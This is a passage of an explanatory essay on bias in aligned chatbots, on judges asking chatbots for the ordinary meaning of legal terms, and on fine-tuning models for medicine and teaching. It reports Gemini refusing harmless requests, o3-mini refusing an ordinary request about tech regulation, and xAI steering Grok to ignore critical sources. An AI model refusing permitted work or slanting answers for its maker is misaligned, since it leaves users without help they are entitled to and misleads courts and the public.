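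| Invented results | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Openly stereotyped answers to direct questions | 12% | 1% |
| Files recommended with a group A name | 71% | 74% |
| Files recommended with a group B name | 65% | 68% |
| Gap in recommendations | 6 points | 6 points |

Pupils in group B would still get 60 fewer recommendations per 1,000 files than pupils in group A with identical records, even though the developer could truthfully say it had cut stereotyped answers by more than 90%.

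Six points is also a net figure. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so even two identical files may get different answers. Suppose that after the training the chatbot recommended only the A copy in 160 pairs and only the B copy in 100, and treated both copies alike in the other 740. If names made no difference, each of the 260 split pairs would be equally likely to favor either copy, and the typical imbalance would be about the square root of 260, or 16. The actual imbalance is 60, so chance is a poor explanation. With only 100 pairs and the same rates, the split would be 16 against 10, an imbalance of 6, when chance alone would typically produce about 5. A teacher who tried a dozen pairs would learn almost nothing about the bias, and a teacher who read one recommendation for one real pupil would learn nothing.

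### What people see and what they don't

The best-known version of this test for language models comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with Standard American English translations. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They placed each version in a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be", then compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "intelligent" and "lazy". Nothing in the text mentioned race. People who write in different dialects often write about different things, so they also ran the test on unmatched tweets and found broadly the same results.

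Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so their figures are dated. When they asked openly about African Americans, the words GPT-4 linked most strongly with the group included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When only the dialect differed, the words it linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". They also ran hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants already guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. No court would convict on such evidence, so the rates don't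 predict real verdicts. The gaps are still informative because, when the same text was translated between dialects, only the dialect could have caused them.

To test the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives from −2, very negative, to 2, very positive. The average for open descriptions of African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for the dialect test rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. This is only one pair of models, and OpenAI changed other things between them, so human feedback may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training removes bias from a model generally.

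Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. This wording suggests that the model has a private opinion and has learned to hide it, which the experiment doesn't show. Preference training offers a simpler explanation. Raters compare answers to the same request and prefer a polite description to an openly racist one, so the racist one becomes less probable. But a rater who reads a model's assessment of a job applicant doesn't normally see its assessment of the same applicant writing in another dialect. Each assessment can look reasonable on its own, so the training signal contains no information about the unfair difference between them.

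Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found the same split in models that had passed the usual tests. On a standard set of questions that invite stereotyped guesses, GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when the text gave too little information to answer. Bai and colleagues then asked it to put "black" or "white" next to each of 16 words. In the example they print, it put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones.

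Bias in a word-association test may not matter much, so Bai and colleagues also tested decisions. In one test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to say who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Across eight aligned models, they found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in the word tests and on 19 in the decision tests. The bias was smaller and more variable in the decisions. The models declined to answer in about 20% of the decision tests and in none of the word tests, which fits the idea that training has most effect where a request looks sensitive.

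Bai and colleagues tested aligned models in spring 2024 without testing the same models before alignment. Their results therefore show that plenty of bias remained, but not whether alignment had reduced it, increased it or left it unchanged.

### Bias that training adds

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, with the aligned version that Meta built on it, using 9,232 prompts. Some prompts asked openly whether the model agreed that "black" goes with, say, a revolver and "white" with a wallet. The base model gave the biased answer 49.6% of the time and the aligned model 8.1%. Other prompts asked the model to do the matching itself. An even-handed model would pair "black" with the bad item half the time. The base model did so 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%.

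The rise in the last figure suggests that alignment can add bias as well as remove it. To find out why, Sun and colleagues looked inside a smaller Llama 3 model. They copied the network's internal numbers for "black" and "white" during the matching task and inserted them into a separate question about whether a blank referred to race or colour. The answer shifted towards colour with numbers from the aligned model, but leaned slightly towards race with numbers from the base model. They also did the reverse, inserting numbers from a phrase that was plainly about race into the matching task. The aligned model's biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which removes a little over half of the excess above 50%. Sun and colleagues think that the training against racist answers takes effect only when the network has detected that race is involved, and that alignment made this less likely where the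 wording was ambiguous.

If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, though, it may pair the word with agony and guilt because of English idioms such as "black mood" and "blackmail", rather than any association with Black people. The results partly support this reading. The aligned model's figure was almost unchanged, at 93.6%, when the prompt made clear that it meant colours, but was 38.5% when the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead. The base model may also have scored closer to 50% because it was worse at following the instructions, since muddled answers move a score towards the middle. The rise to 91.4% is therefore good evidence that alignment can strengthen an association, but much weaker evidence that it made the model more prejudiced against people.

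The 38.5% is also on the other side of 50%, meaning that with names, the aligned model gave the bad items to the white-sounding ones more often than not. Bai and colleagues found something similar for sexual orientation, where the models they tested favoured gay candidates. Neither result proves that training pushed the models past the neutral point, but if alignment only removed bias, that would not explain a reversal.

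Raters' preferences are another possible source of bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American English, often scored it below text in white mainstream English, and steered conversations towards the mainstream variety. Even a small difference in reward has an effect. If β, which sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model, is 0.5, then a reward lower by 0.25 cuts an answer's odds against an equally good rival by about 40%. This bias affects how a chatbot writes more directly than how it judges the people who write to it. Still, the stage of training meant to make a model considerate can also teach it that one group's English is worse, much as raters' opinions might give it a political slant.

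Bias can come from attempts to clean the data as well as from the data itself. Developers normally filter web text before training on it, partly to remove abuse, although the UK Government tells civil servants that generative models learn from "vast amounts of unfiltered data scraped from the internet". According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, these filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. Filtering meant to reduce bias can therefore leave a model with fewer ordinary examples of how a group of people writes.

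The most public case of overcorrection involved Google's Gemini chatbot. Image generators tended to show mostly white people when a request didn't specify race, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. In February 2024, users who asked for images of German soldiers from 1943 received Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers produced similar results. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice-president in charge, explained that the tuning had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

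Gemini's mistake came from a correction, not simply from the data. Photographs of the German army in 1943 would have led a model to draw white soldiers. The correction was reasonable for "a doctor" or "a person walking a dog" but absurd for a historical event. Raghavan's word "tuned" doesn't make clear whether Google changed the model's weights or added words to users' requests before they reached the model.

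### From one task to another

A developer who knows about a gap can train against it directly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The researchers first had three models, all already trained by their developers to be helpful and harmless, rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated the tweets in African American English worse, and the gap grew when the prompt showed both versions of a tweet side by side. It grew again when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues had found the opposite for open mentions of race, so naming a group does not reliably improve a model's behaviour. The effect of side-by-side comparison was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

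Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same score, and chose the score for the Standard American English version as the correct one. This narrowed the average gap on some traits when a model rated one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it compared two tweets. Telling the model in the prompt to be fair also helped in most cases, though the results varied from run to run. If a model overrates the intelligence of people who write standard English, this fine-tuning trains it to overrate the writers of the other version by the same amount.

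Many institutions want a chatbot to compare cases, as when a school ranks bursary applications or a council decides which complaint to answer first. Kondapally and colleagues found the larger gap in this kind of judgment. A supplier that tested its tool on one application at a time could therefore honestly report a small gap.

In medicine, the cue is usually a plain statement about the patient. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, while keeping the clinical details identical. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the hospital group's own account, reports more than 1.7 million answers in total, or about six per model for each version of a case. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for those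 described as having low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for others, and that the patterns held across all nine models.

These patients' backgrounds were stated openly, so the models did not have to infer them from dialect. A chatbot that would refuse to say that gay people are mentally ill can still recommend mental health assessments for them more often, because such a recommendation looks like caution. Some of the gaps meant more care. The models directed patients labelled as Black or homeless towards urgent care and invasive procedures more often, which might help some of them and expose others to needless risk.

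A matched pair reveals bias only if the changed detail should make no difference. Income seems clearly irrelevant to whether a patient needs a CT scan. Homelessness is a less clear case, because a doctor might reasonably keep a patient in hospital who has nowhere to recover. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences. That answers much of the objection, though perhaps not in every case. Omar and colleagues tested finished models, so their figures can't show how much of the gap came from pretraining.

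*Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that instructions in the prompt also reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases. A hospital that added such instructions would still have to check the remaining third.

### Newer models

Gaps look much smaller in some recent medical tests. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, published in May 2026, covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A patient's sex made no detectable difference to GPT-5.4's recommendations. Claude gave women a slightly better outlook, by 0.043 on a five-point scale, which is equivalent to moving about one patient in 23 by a single category. Claude also expressed more confidence for every non-white group, but by less than half a point out of 100. With this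 many assessments, even a difference too small for a dentist to notice can be statistically significant.

The tasks are too different to conclude that developers have largely fixed the problem Omar and colleagues found. A dental X-ray contains most of the information needed for the task, while a note from an emergency department leaves more room for assumptions about the patient.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, published a month later, reports less reassuring results for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models diagnosed 286 published cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. With a basic prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons, and in four of these, Black patients got the less accurate diagnoses. When the prompt told the models to reason step by step before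 answering, no significant differences remained, although overall accuracy was about the same. The test may have missed small gaps, but the result is encouraging because many newer models reason this way without being told to. It also means that the size of a model's bias can depend on whether it reasons before answering, which has nothing to do with bias training.

Bias against dialects has improved least. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgments relevant to housing. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Each dialect drew different stereotypes, so the models were not simply marking down anything non-standard. The problem has persisted through two years of new models since Hofmann and colleagues described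 it. Developers have strong reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting people, because users notice and complain, but a tenant has no way to know that a model

judged their email slightly less favorably.

### What a judge can correct

The judiciary is right to tell judges to expect bias after alignment, and right to say only that alignment "perhaps" reduces it. It also refers judges to the Equal Treatment Bench Book, their handbook on treating people fairly in court, which is a sensible reference for deciding whether an AI summary has been unfair to a witness.

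The claim that AI output will "inevitably reflect" the biases in its training data is less accurate. Much of the open racism on the web never reaches a chatbot's answers, because developers filter and train against it, while Gemini's images of Black and Asian soldiers came from Google's correction. The mistake matters mainly because a judge who expects bias to carry over from the internet will look for offensive or one-sided wording, which is the kind of bias that training removes best. The gaps that Hofmann, Bai and Omar measured appear only when someone compares many cases. A judge with one summary of one witness statement has no other cases to compare it with, and so can't do much about "the need to correct this" beyond reading the statement itself, which the judiciary also requires.

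The judiciary lists prioritising emails, a ranking task, among the useful tasks for AI. Some of those emails will come from people without lawyers, writing as they speak. The dialect studies used tweets scored for rudeness, so they don't show whether a chatbot would rank those people's emails lower. A test on a few thousand matched emails could show this. No individual judge has the time to run that test, but the body that supplies the software does, and the *AI Playbook* already tells public bodies to measure decisions group by group. HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts of England and Wales, is among the organisations the UK Government thanks for helping to write it.

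## Can judges learn ordinary meaning from an aligned chatbot?

A judge can check a chatbot's summary of a witness statement by reading the statement, but its account of a word's ordinary meaning is harder to check because no single document contains the answer. American judges often need to know this meaning because many are textualists, who hold that a law means what its words would convey to an ordinary reader. They have looked for it in dictionaries and, more recently, in surveys and searchable collections of text. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, tried asking ChatGPT.

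### A trampoline, a robbery and a dog

Newsom's first experiment came in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, which Waldon and colleagues describe. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline for a family by digging a pit, building a concrete-block wall and capping it with wood. A girl allegedly hit her face on the wood, and Snell sought coverage under an insurance policy for his "landscaping". The court ruled on other grounds, but Newsom had spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on the word "landscaping" and wrote a separate opinion about it.

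Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It described changing the visible features of land for looks or use, and its examples included paths, fences and water features. When he asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?", it answered that it could be. Google's Bard gave a similar definition but was less definite about the trampoline. Newsom had at first thought the idea of asking chatbots about ordinary meaning "positively ludicrous", but he ended as "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

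In *United States v. Deleon*, later that year, the court had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" someone, which calls for a tougher sentence under the federal sentencing guidelines. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a shop cashier, taken the money and left in about a minute. The court followed its own precedents and held that he had physically restrained the cashier. Newsom again wrote separately. ChatGPT's definition of the phrase mentioned holding someone down and using handcuffs or straps. Claude gave him two slightly different answers to the same question, which bothered him, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. He found that the 30 answers shared a common core, the use of bodily contact or some physical object. That would seem to favour Deleon, who had only pointed a gun.

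*Ross v. United States* (2025) concerned a fact about the world more than the meaning of a word. Nina Ross had left a dog in her car for over an hour on a hot day, and the District of Columbia's highest court overturned her conviction for animal cruelty because the evidence didn't prove that the dog was likely to come to harm. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that everyone knows the danger. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) recounts that he asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car in those conditions is harmful and received an "unequivocal 'yes'". When he asked about a German shepherd left outside for five hours in the cold, the answers amounted to "it depends".

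Deahl wrote that ChatGPT was "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, but he still counted its answers in his favour. His colleagues took other views, according to *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025). Judge Vijay Shanker, writing for the court, rejected ChatGPT as a reliable guide to what people know. Judge John Howard was hopeful about courts using AI, provided they dealt with security and privacy.

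Newsom's main argument was about training data. Chatbots learn from text ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, he wrote, so they can predict how "ordinary people ordinarily use words and phrases in ordinary life". This assumes that a chatbot's answers reflect everyday writing, and that asking it a question is an easy substitute for surveying everyone. He warned that chatbots make things up, that their training text misses speech and people who are offline, and that someone might manipulate the answers. He also said he did not know exactly which data the companies used. He thought chatbots were better suited to explaining how people use a word than to applying it to the facts of a case, although he asked ChatGPT to do the latter in his question about the trampoline.

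Newsom's argument fits a base model, but he was asking chatbots, which have been post-trained. None of the caveats that Waldon and colleagues list concerns post-training, and American judges who turn to Baker and Hobart's chapter for help will not find it covered there either.

### The case against the mirror

Waldon and colleagues reply that the argument rests on four myths: that the training data reflect natural language use, that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, that chatbots can accurately generalise about their training data, and that chatbots are less biased than a judge's traditional tools.

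Their objection to the data is that training text becomes much less natural after pretraining. They quote an instruction set from the AI company Hugging Face that asks which team LeBron James was playing for when he broke a scoring record and gives the answer "Los Angeles Lakers". Most such examples are a single question and answer with no surrounding conversation. An early project built its instruction data by reformatting 62 existing datasets, many of them designed for tasks such as translation and summarising. Preference data record exchanges between a person and a machine, or between two machines. Even pretraining collections now contain a lot of computer code and probably the output of earlier chatbots. Developers train on the least natural text last, so the finished model is tuned to predict that text.

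Users can sometimes see the effect. ChatGPT became known for using "delve" far more often than most Americans do. Curl and colleagues attribute this to the workers who produced much of its post-training data in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. Waldon and colleagues say only that raters' choices may have pushed models towards such words. Either way, overusing "delve" doesn't prove that a chatbot is wrong about what "landscaping" covers, since a person can have an odd style and still know what words mean.

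The second myth comes closer to the judge's question, because some post-training examples are about language. One entry in the Hugging Face set is a request for alternatives to "expected" in "what we have expected". The model answer includes "what we have waited" and "what we have accustomed", neither of which is good English. In the Nvidia entry on rhymes for "flung", a list with three false rhymes still earned 3 out of 4 for helpfulness. If raters based in the United States let those errors pass, a judge can't assume they caught subtler mistakes about the scope of a word.

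The harm done by one bad score depends on the scores other answers receive. If a correct list of rhymes would have earned 4 out of 4, training on these ratings would still favour the correct list. Waldon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how post-training affects judgments about meaning. They also offer the best defence of Newsom, which is that post-training may only teach a model to present what it learned about ordinary English in pretraining as a useful answer.

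Their third point, that a model can use a word one way and describe it another, would apply even if every training example were perfect. Waldon and colleagues cite experiments by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who found that models generally give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", but may contradict those probabilities when asked whether a sentence is good English. Similarly, a model might give the phrase "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" a very low probability and still answer yes to Newsom. That answer could come more from what people say about words online, in dictionaries and language forums, than from how they use them.

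As for bias, Waldon and colleagues made subtle changes to questions like Newsom's and got opposite answers. A judge's wording could influence the answer in the same way, either by accident or on purpose to get a particular result.

### Models before and after post-training

Two studies have compared models with and without post-training on questions of meaning. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, took five contract disputes, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 rewordings of each, and measured how various models divided their probability between the two possible readings. Small changes in wording often shifted that division substantially. Some rewordings changed the question as well as the style, so part of the shift may have been a reasonable response to a different question. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), which Waldon and colleagues quote, Choi found that the effect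 of post-training was "not uniform" and depended on both the question and the model family.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) used more disputes and fewer, stricter rewordings. They took 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. An earlier survey had collected about 30 judgments on each scenario from native English speakers in the United States. In one scenario, a minor accident damages a GPS device inside a car, and the question is whether ordinary speakers would call the device an "accessory". The researchers asked 15 models about each scenario in nine forms, such as "yes or no", "no or yes", and "do you agree" that the policy covers the loss. Six of the models came in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

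The table shows how many of the 138 scenarios each version said the policy covered, using the plain yes-or-no form. Most people said the policy covered the loss in 84 of them. The table also gives R², which measures how closely a model's probabilities track the share of people who answered "covered", from 0 for no straight-line relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Each R² comes from whichever of the nine forms suited that model best.

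| Model | "Covered", base | "Covered", tuned | Best R², base | Best R², tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 138 | 138 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 127 | 53 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 28 | 59 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 70 | 53 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 39 | 131 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Post-training had no consistent slant across the models, such as a habit of agreeing. The number of "covered" answers fell in three models, rose in two and did not change in one. The tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama classed none of the claims as covered, while the tuned Gemma classed nearly all of them as covered. An insurer or policyholder who knew only that a model had been instruction-tuned could not have predicted which side it would favour.

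The R² figures are a problem for the critics as well as for Newsom. Curl and colleagues argue that post-training moves a model away from ordinary usage, but here agreement with ordinary people improved in four of the six models and got worse in one. Part of the improvement is probably because base models are bad at answering questions of any kind, so their scores may understate what they learned about words. The two versions of the largest Llama also come from different releases, so instruction tuning may not be the only difference between them. Still, a judge could not recover ordinary meaning just by using a model without post-training, since the best base model had an R² of only 0.25.

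GPT-4, the only commercial chatbot model in the test, did best, with an R² of 0.60. When the researchers used the human answers to choose the most favourable cut-off for its probabilities, it matched the majority in 83% of scenarios. Answering "covered" every time would have matched it in 61%. Some of GPT-4's mistakes were large. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and paint runs through the floor. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe". GPT-4 gave a high probability that she was covered, but only 17% of people thought she was.

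Whether a chatbot is accurate enough to help judges depends on how well judges do without it. Purushothama and colleagues discuss a study by Eric Martínez, which found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of disputes from past US cases, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. He concluded that models can track that view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues answer that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Martínez's comparison is the fairer test, because judges give no reliable sign of when they are wrong either. But a second opinion helps only if it is right in cases where the judge is wrong, and we can't tell whether it is from two similar success rates.

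The other weakness is that models' answers change when a question is reworded, though newer models have improved. Across 15 models and 138 scenarios, models gave the same answer to all nine forms of the question in only nine of 2,070 cases. That figure overstates the problem, because the forms include "do you disagree" that the policy does not cover the loss, which would trip up many people. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 scenarios. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was fairly stable across rewordings when it reasoned before answering. Its agreement with people was still poor, so a judge could get a consistent answer that differs from the one ordinary people would give.

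### What the proponents offer

Supporters of the method argue that the alternatives are expensive or easy to manipulate, without claiming that the method is perfect. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) rejects the method but gives an example of the problem that supporters hope to solve. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the rule requiring masks on public transport, partly by choosing between dictionary senses of "sanitation". Few litigants can pay for a survey to answer an argument like that, but anybody can question a chatbot.

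Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman make this case most fully in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They propose chatbots as a tool for courts with little money, not as a replacement for the judge, and they look at a model's probabilities as well as its words. In one example, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the clause to OpenAI's davinci-003, which assigned a probability of 94.72% to the word "second" and 0.68% to "first".

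Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat the result, but OpenAI had withdrawn davinci-003. The replacement it recommended favoured "first" by more than two to one. That model's choice also depended on how its answer began. It favoured "first" in "the ___ filing" and "second", by five to one, in "the date of the ___ filing". Answers were even less reliable when the question was multiple choice. GPT-3.5 put 91% on option A whichever date it was, and Claude 3 Sonnet put at least 94% on it.

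Two later models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, were less sensitive to the order of the options, but the couple's names affected their answers. GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second date 18.3% of the time when Jennie had filed and Mark was paying, and 49.0% of the time when the researchers swapped the names. As in matched-pair tests for bias, the swap should make no difference. All of these models are old now, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether pretraining, post-training or something else produced the differences. But a judge who came to the case after OpenAI's update might have decided it the opposite way from one who relied on davinci-003.

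In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams answer part of this criticism by first testing their method against people's answers. They start from a standard puzzle in legal philosophy about which things a "no vehicles in the park" sign keeps out. Kevin Tobia, one of Waldon's co-authors, had already asked more than 2,800 English speakers whether buses, bicycles, skateboards and other objects are vehicles. Engel and McAdams put the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, running each prompt 100 times, and compared several ways of asking. Some failed, and the best was to ask the model what people believe and have it reply on a rating scale. They conclude that the right prompts can supply useful evidence very cheaply and that the wrong ones produce "a form of junk science".

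They could tell the right prompts from the wrong ones because they had Tobia's survey. A judge interpreting a new word has no such survey, and would not need the chatbot if there were one. The prompt that works for "vehicle" may also work for "landscaping", but someone would have to test it on many words. Purushothama and colleagues found that the form of question that best matched human answers differed from model to model, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a prompt that works generally.

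Newsom also ran a prompt many times in *Deleon*. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite the law professor Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert, who point out that repeated answers resemble one person answering the same question again and again, so 30 matching answers are not like 30 people agreeing. Preference training can make this problem worse by turning a narrow lead into near-unanimity. Suppose 55% of people would call the trampoline landscaping, and a base model answers yes 55% of the time. If raters give a yes a reward 1 higher than a no, and β is 0.5, the formula for preference training multiplies the odds of a yes by exp(2), or about 7.4. The trained model would then answer yes about 90% of the time, or in about 27 of 30 tries, although people were almost evenly split.

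These numbers are invented, but the insurance tests produced a pattern that fits them. In every pair of models, the tuned version gave a wider range of probabilities than the base version. OLMo's probability of "covered" ranged from 0.19 to 0.56 before tuning and from 0.00 to 0.99 after. Purushothama and colleagues warn against reading such figures as confidence, and judges should be equally wary of reading them as the share of people who would answer "covered".

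Grimmelmann and colleagues divide the problem into two gaps. The reliability gap concerns whether a method gives the same result when repeated with trivial changes, and the epistemic gap concerns whether it measures the right thing. Their example of the second is a poll asking cereal buyers the temperature of the sun, which could be flawlessly conducted and still reveal nothing about the sun. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, has argued that consulting a model trained on the internet about ordinary English should be about as controversial as using GPS for directions. But engineers can explain from physics why a GPS reading is accurate, whereas nobody can derive the accuracy of a chatbot's definitions from the size of its training data. The case for trusting those definitions therefore has to come from testing them against people's answers.

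### Companies' influence over the answer

Curl and colleagues think better tests would not be enough, because private companies control the models. Anthropic has trained its assistant on a list of principles that the company chose and published. Elon Musk's company xAI at one point instructed its Grok 3 chatbot to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company's head of engineering blamed an employee who had not asked permission, and said xAI had reversed the change. Curl and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of laws that could inspire a new one aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI, and it refused. When they named Anthropic instead, o3-mini suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

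Curl and colleagues fear that a company could quietly train a model to read contracts and statutes in its own favour. AI companies have little stake in a dispute about trampolines, but Musk's companies are often in court, and AI developers have an obvious interest in how courts read copyright and liability law. The examples show that companies can shape answers and sometimes do. None shows anyone tilting the meaning of a legal term, and the o3-mini refusal comes from a single test. Most of the examples involve something other than post-training. The Grok instruction was part of a system prompt, and Curl and colleagues attribute the o3-mini refusal to a filter. Companies can change system prompts and filters overnight, so two judges who ask the same question a week apart may be using different systems.

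Curl and colleagues argue that a chatbot is much more tempting to defer to than a dictionary, because a dictionary only defines a word, while a chatbot will say whether the word fits the facts of a particular case. This is their reply to the objection that judges already trust dictionary publishers, which are private companies too. They also make a good comparison with law clerks, since a judge picks and supervises a clerk and would object to one who took instructions from OpenAI.

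### What a judge can do with the answer

Post-training gives judges one more source of uncertainty, and the evidence doesn't support correcting for it in a fixed direction or by a standard amount. Post-training made some models' answers more favorable to policyholders and others' less so, and it usually brought the answers somewhat closer to those of ordinary people. Lee and Egbert worry that raters who are not native English speakers may have skewed how chatbots reflect American usage. They may be right, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

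Using an open model removes some of the uncertainty. Waldon and colleagues recommend using models whose weights and training data are public, recording the settings, and trying several models and wordings. Another court could then repeat the exercise on the same version. That is impossible for the prenuptial agreement because davinci-003 has been withdrawn. An open model can still be wrong, however. One of the Llama models, which have public weights, rejected all 138 claims.

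Waldon and colleagues would rather judges ask a chatbot for arguments than for a verdict. A judge in *Deleon* could ask for the best case that pointing a gun at someone is physical restraint, then for the best case that it isn't, and check both against dictionaries and real examples of the phrase. Sycophancy and odd training examples do less damage here, because the judge weighs reasons that anyone can examine and gives no weight to the chatbot's opinion.

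Pruss and Allen doubt that a model could settle such cases even if it predicted exactly what ordinary people think. Someone would still have to decide whether to ask about "vehicle" alone, about vehicles in a park, or about the harm the sign was meant to prevent, and a baby stroller might count as a vehicle under one version of the question but not another. They regard choosing the question as a choice about what the law should do, and they see nothing democratic in leaving that choice to a simulated crowd that never voted on it.

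When the issue is how the public understands a word, a court can survey the public. During argument in a 2021 case about automated phone calls, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary English speakers. If their opinions were evenly divided, a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is wide, but the court would at least know the margin, whereas no one yet knows how far off a chatbot's answer about a new word might be.

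## Does fine-tuning make a general model a medical or teaching specialist?

A judge who asks a chatbot about "landscaping" wants to know how ordinary people use the word, but a hospital or school usually wants specialist knowledge. Official guidance suggests that further training can supply that knowledge. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers, and with enough good data it can add real skill, especially in reading medical images. But it is a poor way to teach new facts, and it can change behaviour unrelated to medicine or teaching.

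### Three official descriptions

WHO describes a supply chain with three roles. A developer, often a large technology company, builds a general model. A provider adapts it by fine-tuning it, building it into other software or adding plug-ins that organise its answers. A deployer, such as a health ministry or hospital, puts the product to use. One organisation can have several roles, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own wards is both provider and deployer.

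This helps show who is responsible for what. But it also makes fine-tuning look like adding a part to a finished machine, so a reader could assume that the developer's test results still hold afterward. WHO does ask governments to require proof of performance from providers. It also warns that models may give wrong answers "even if trained specifically on medical data and health information", and that passing a medical exam is different from providing safe care. Those warnings should keep a doctor from treating a medically trained model as a qualified colleague.

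The comparison with professional schooling fits UNESCO's guidance better. Miao and Holmes suggest that EdGPT might write lesson plans and quizzes for a particular curriculum. They add that the model would need to learn about teaching methods as well as the subject, and they leave open how much it could learn about them.

*AI Insights*, written for British civil servants, lists fine-tuning under "Getting reliable results" as a way to let a model "access and use organisation data". The word "access" fits retrieval, but a fine-tuned model cannot look up the documents it was trained on. Training on them only adjusts the model's weights, so it may reproduce their style perfectly and still get their contents wrong.

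The advice on local development in *AI Insights* requires profiling and security testing before "any model change". The passage is about replacing a small model with a larger one, so a team that retrains its existing model may not realise that the rule should apply to them too.

### Habits, skills and facts

Fine-tuning on example answers makes the words in those answers more probable. If 5,000 example letters all start with the diagnosis, every one of them trains the model towards that layout, but a rare drug interaction may appear in only one. The model therefore learns layout, tone and house abbreviations quickly, and isolated facts slowly.

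Few hospitals or schools would retrain every weight. A common shortcut is low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights W and trains two thin tables of numbers, B and A, whose product is added to them:

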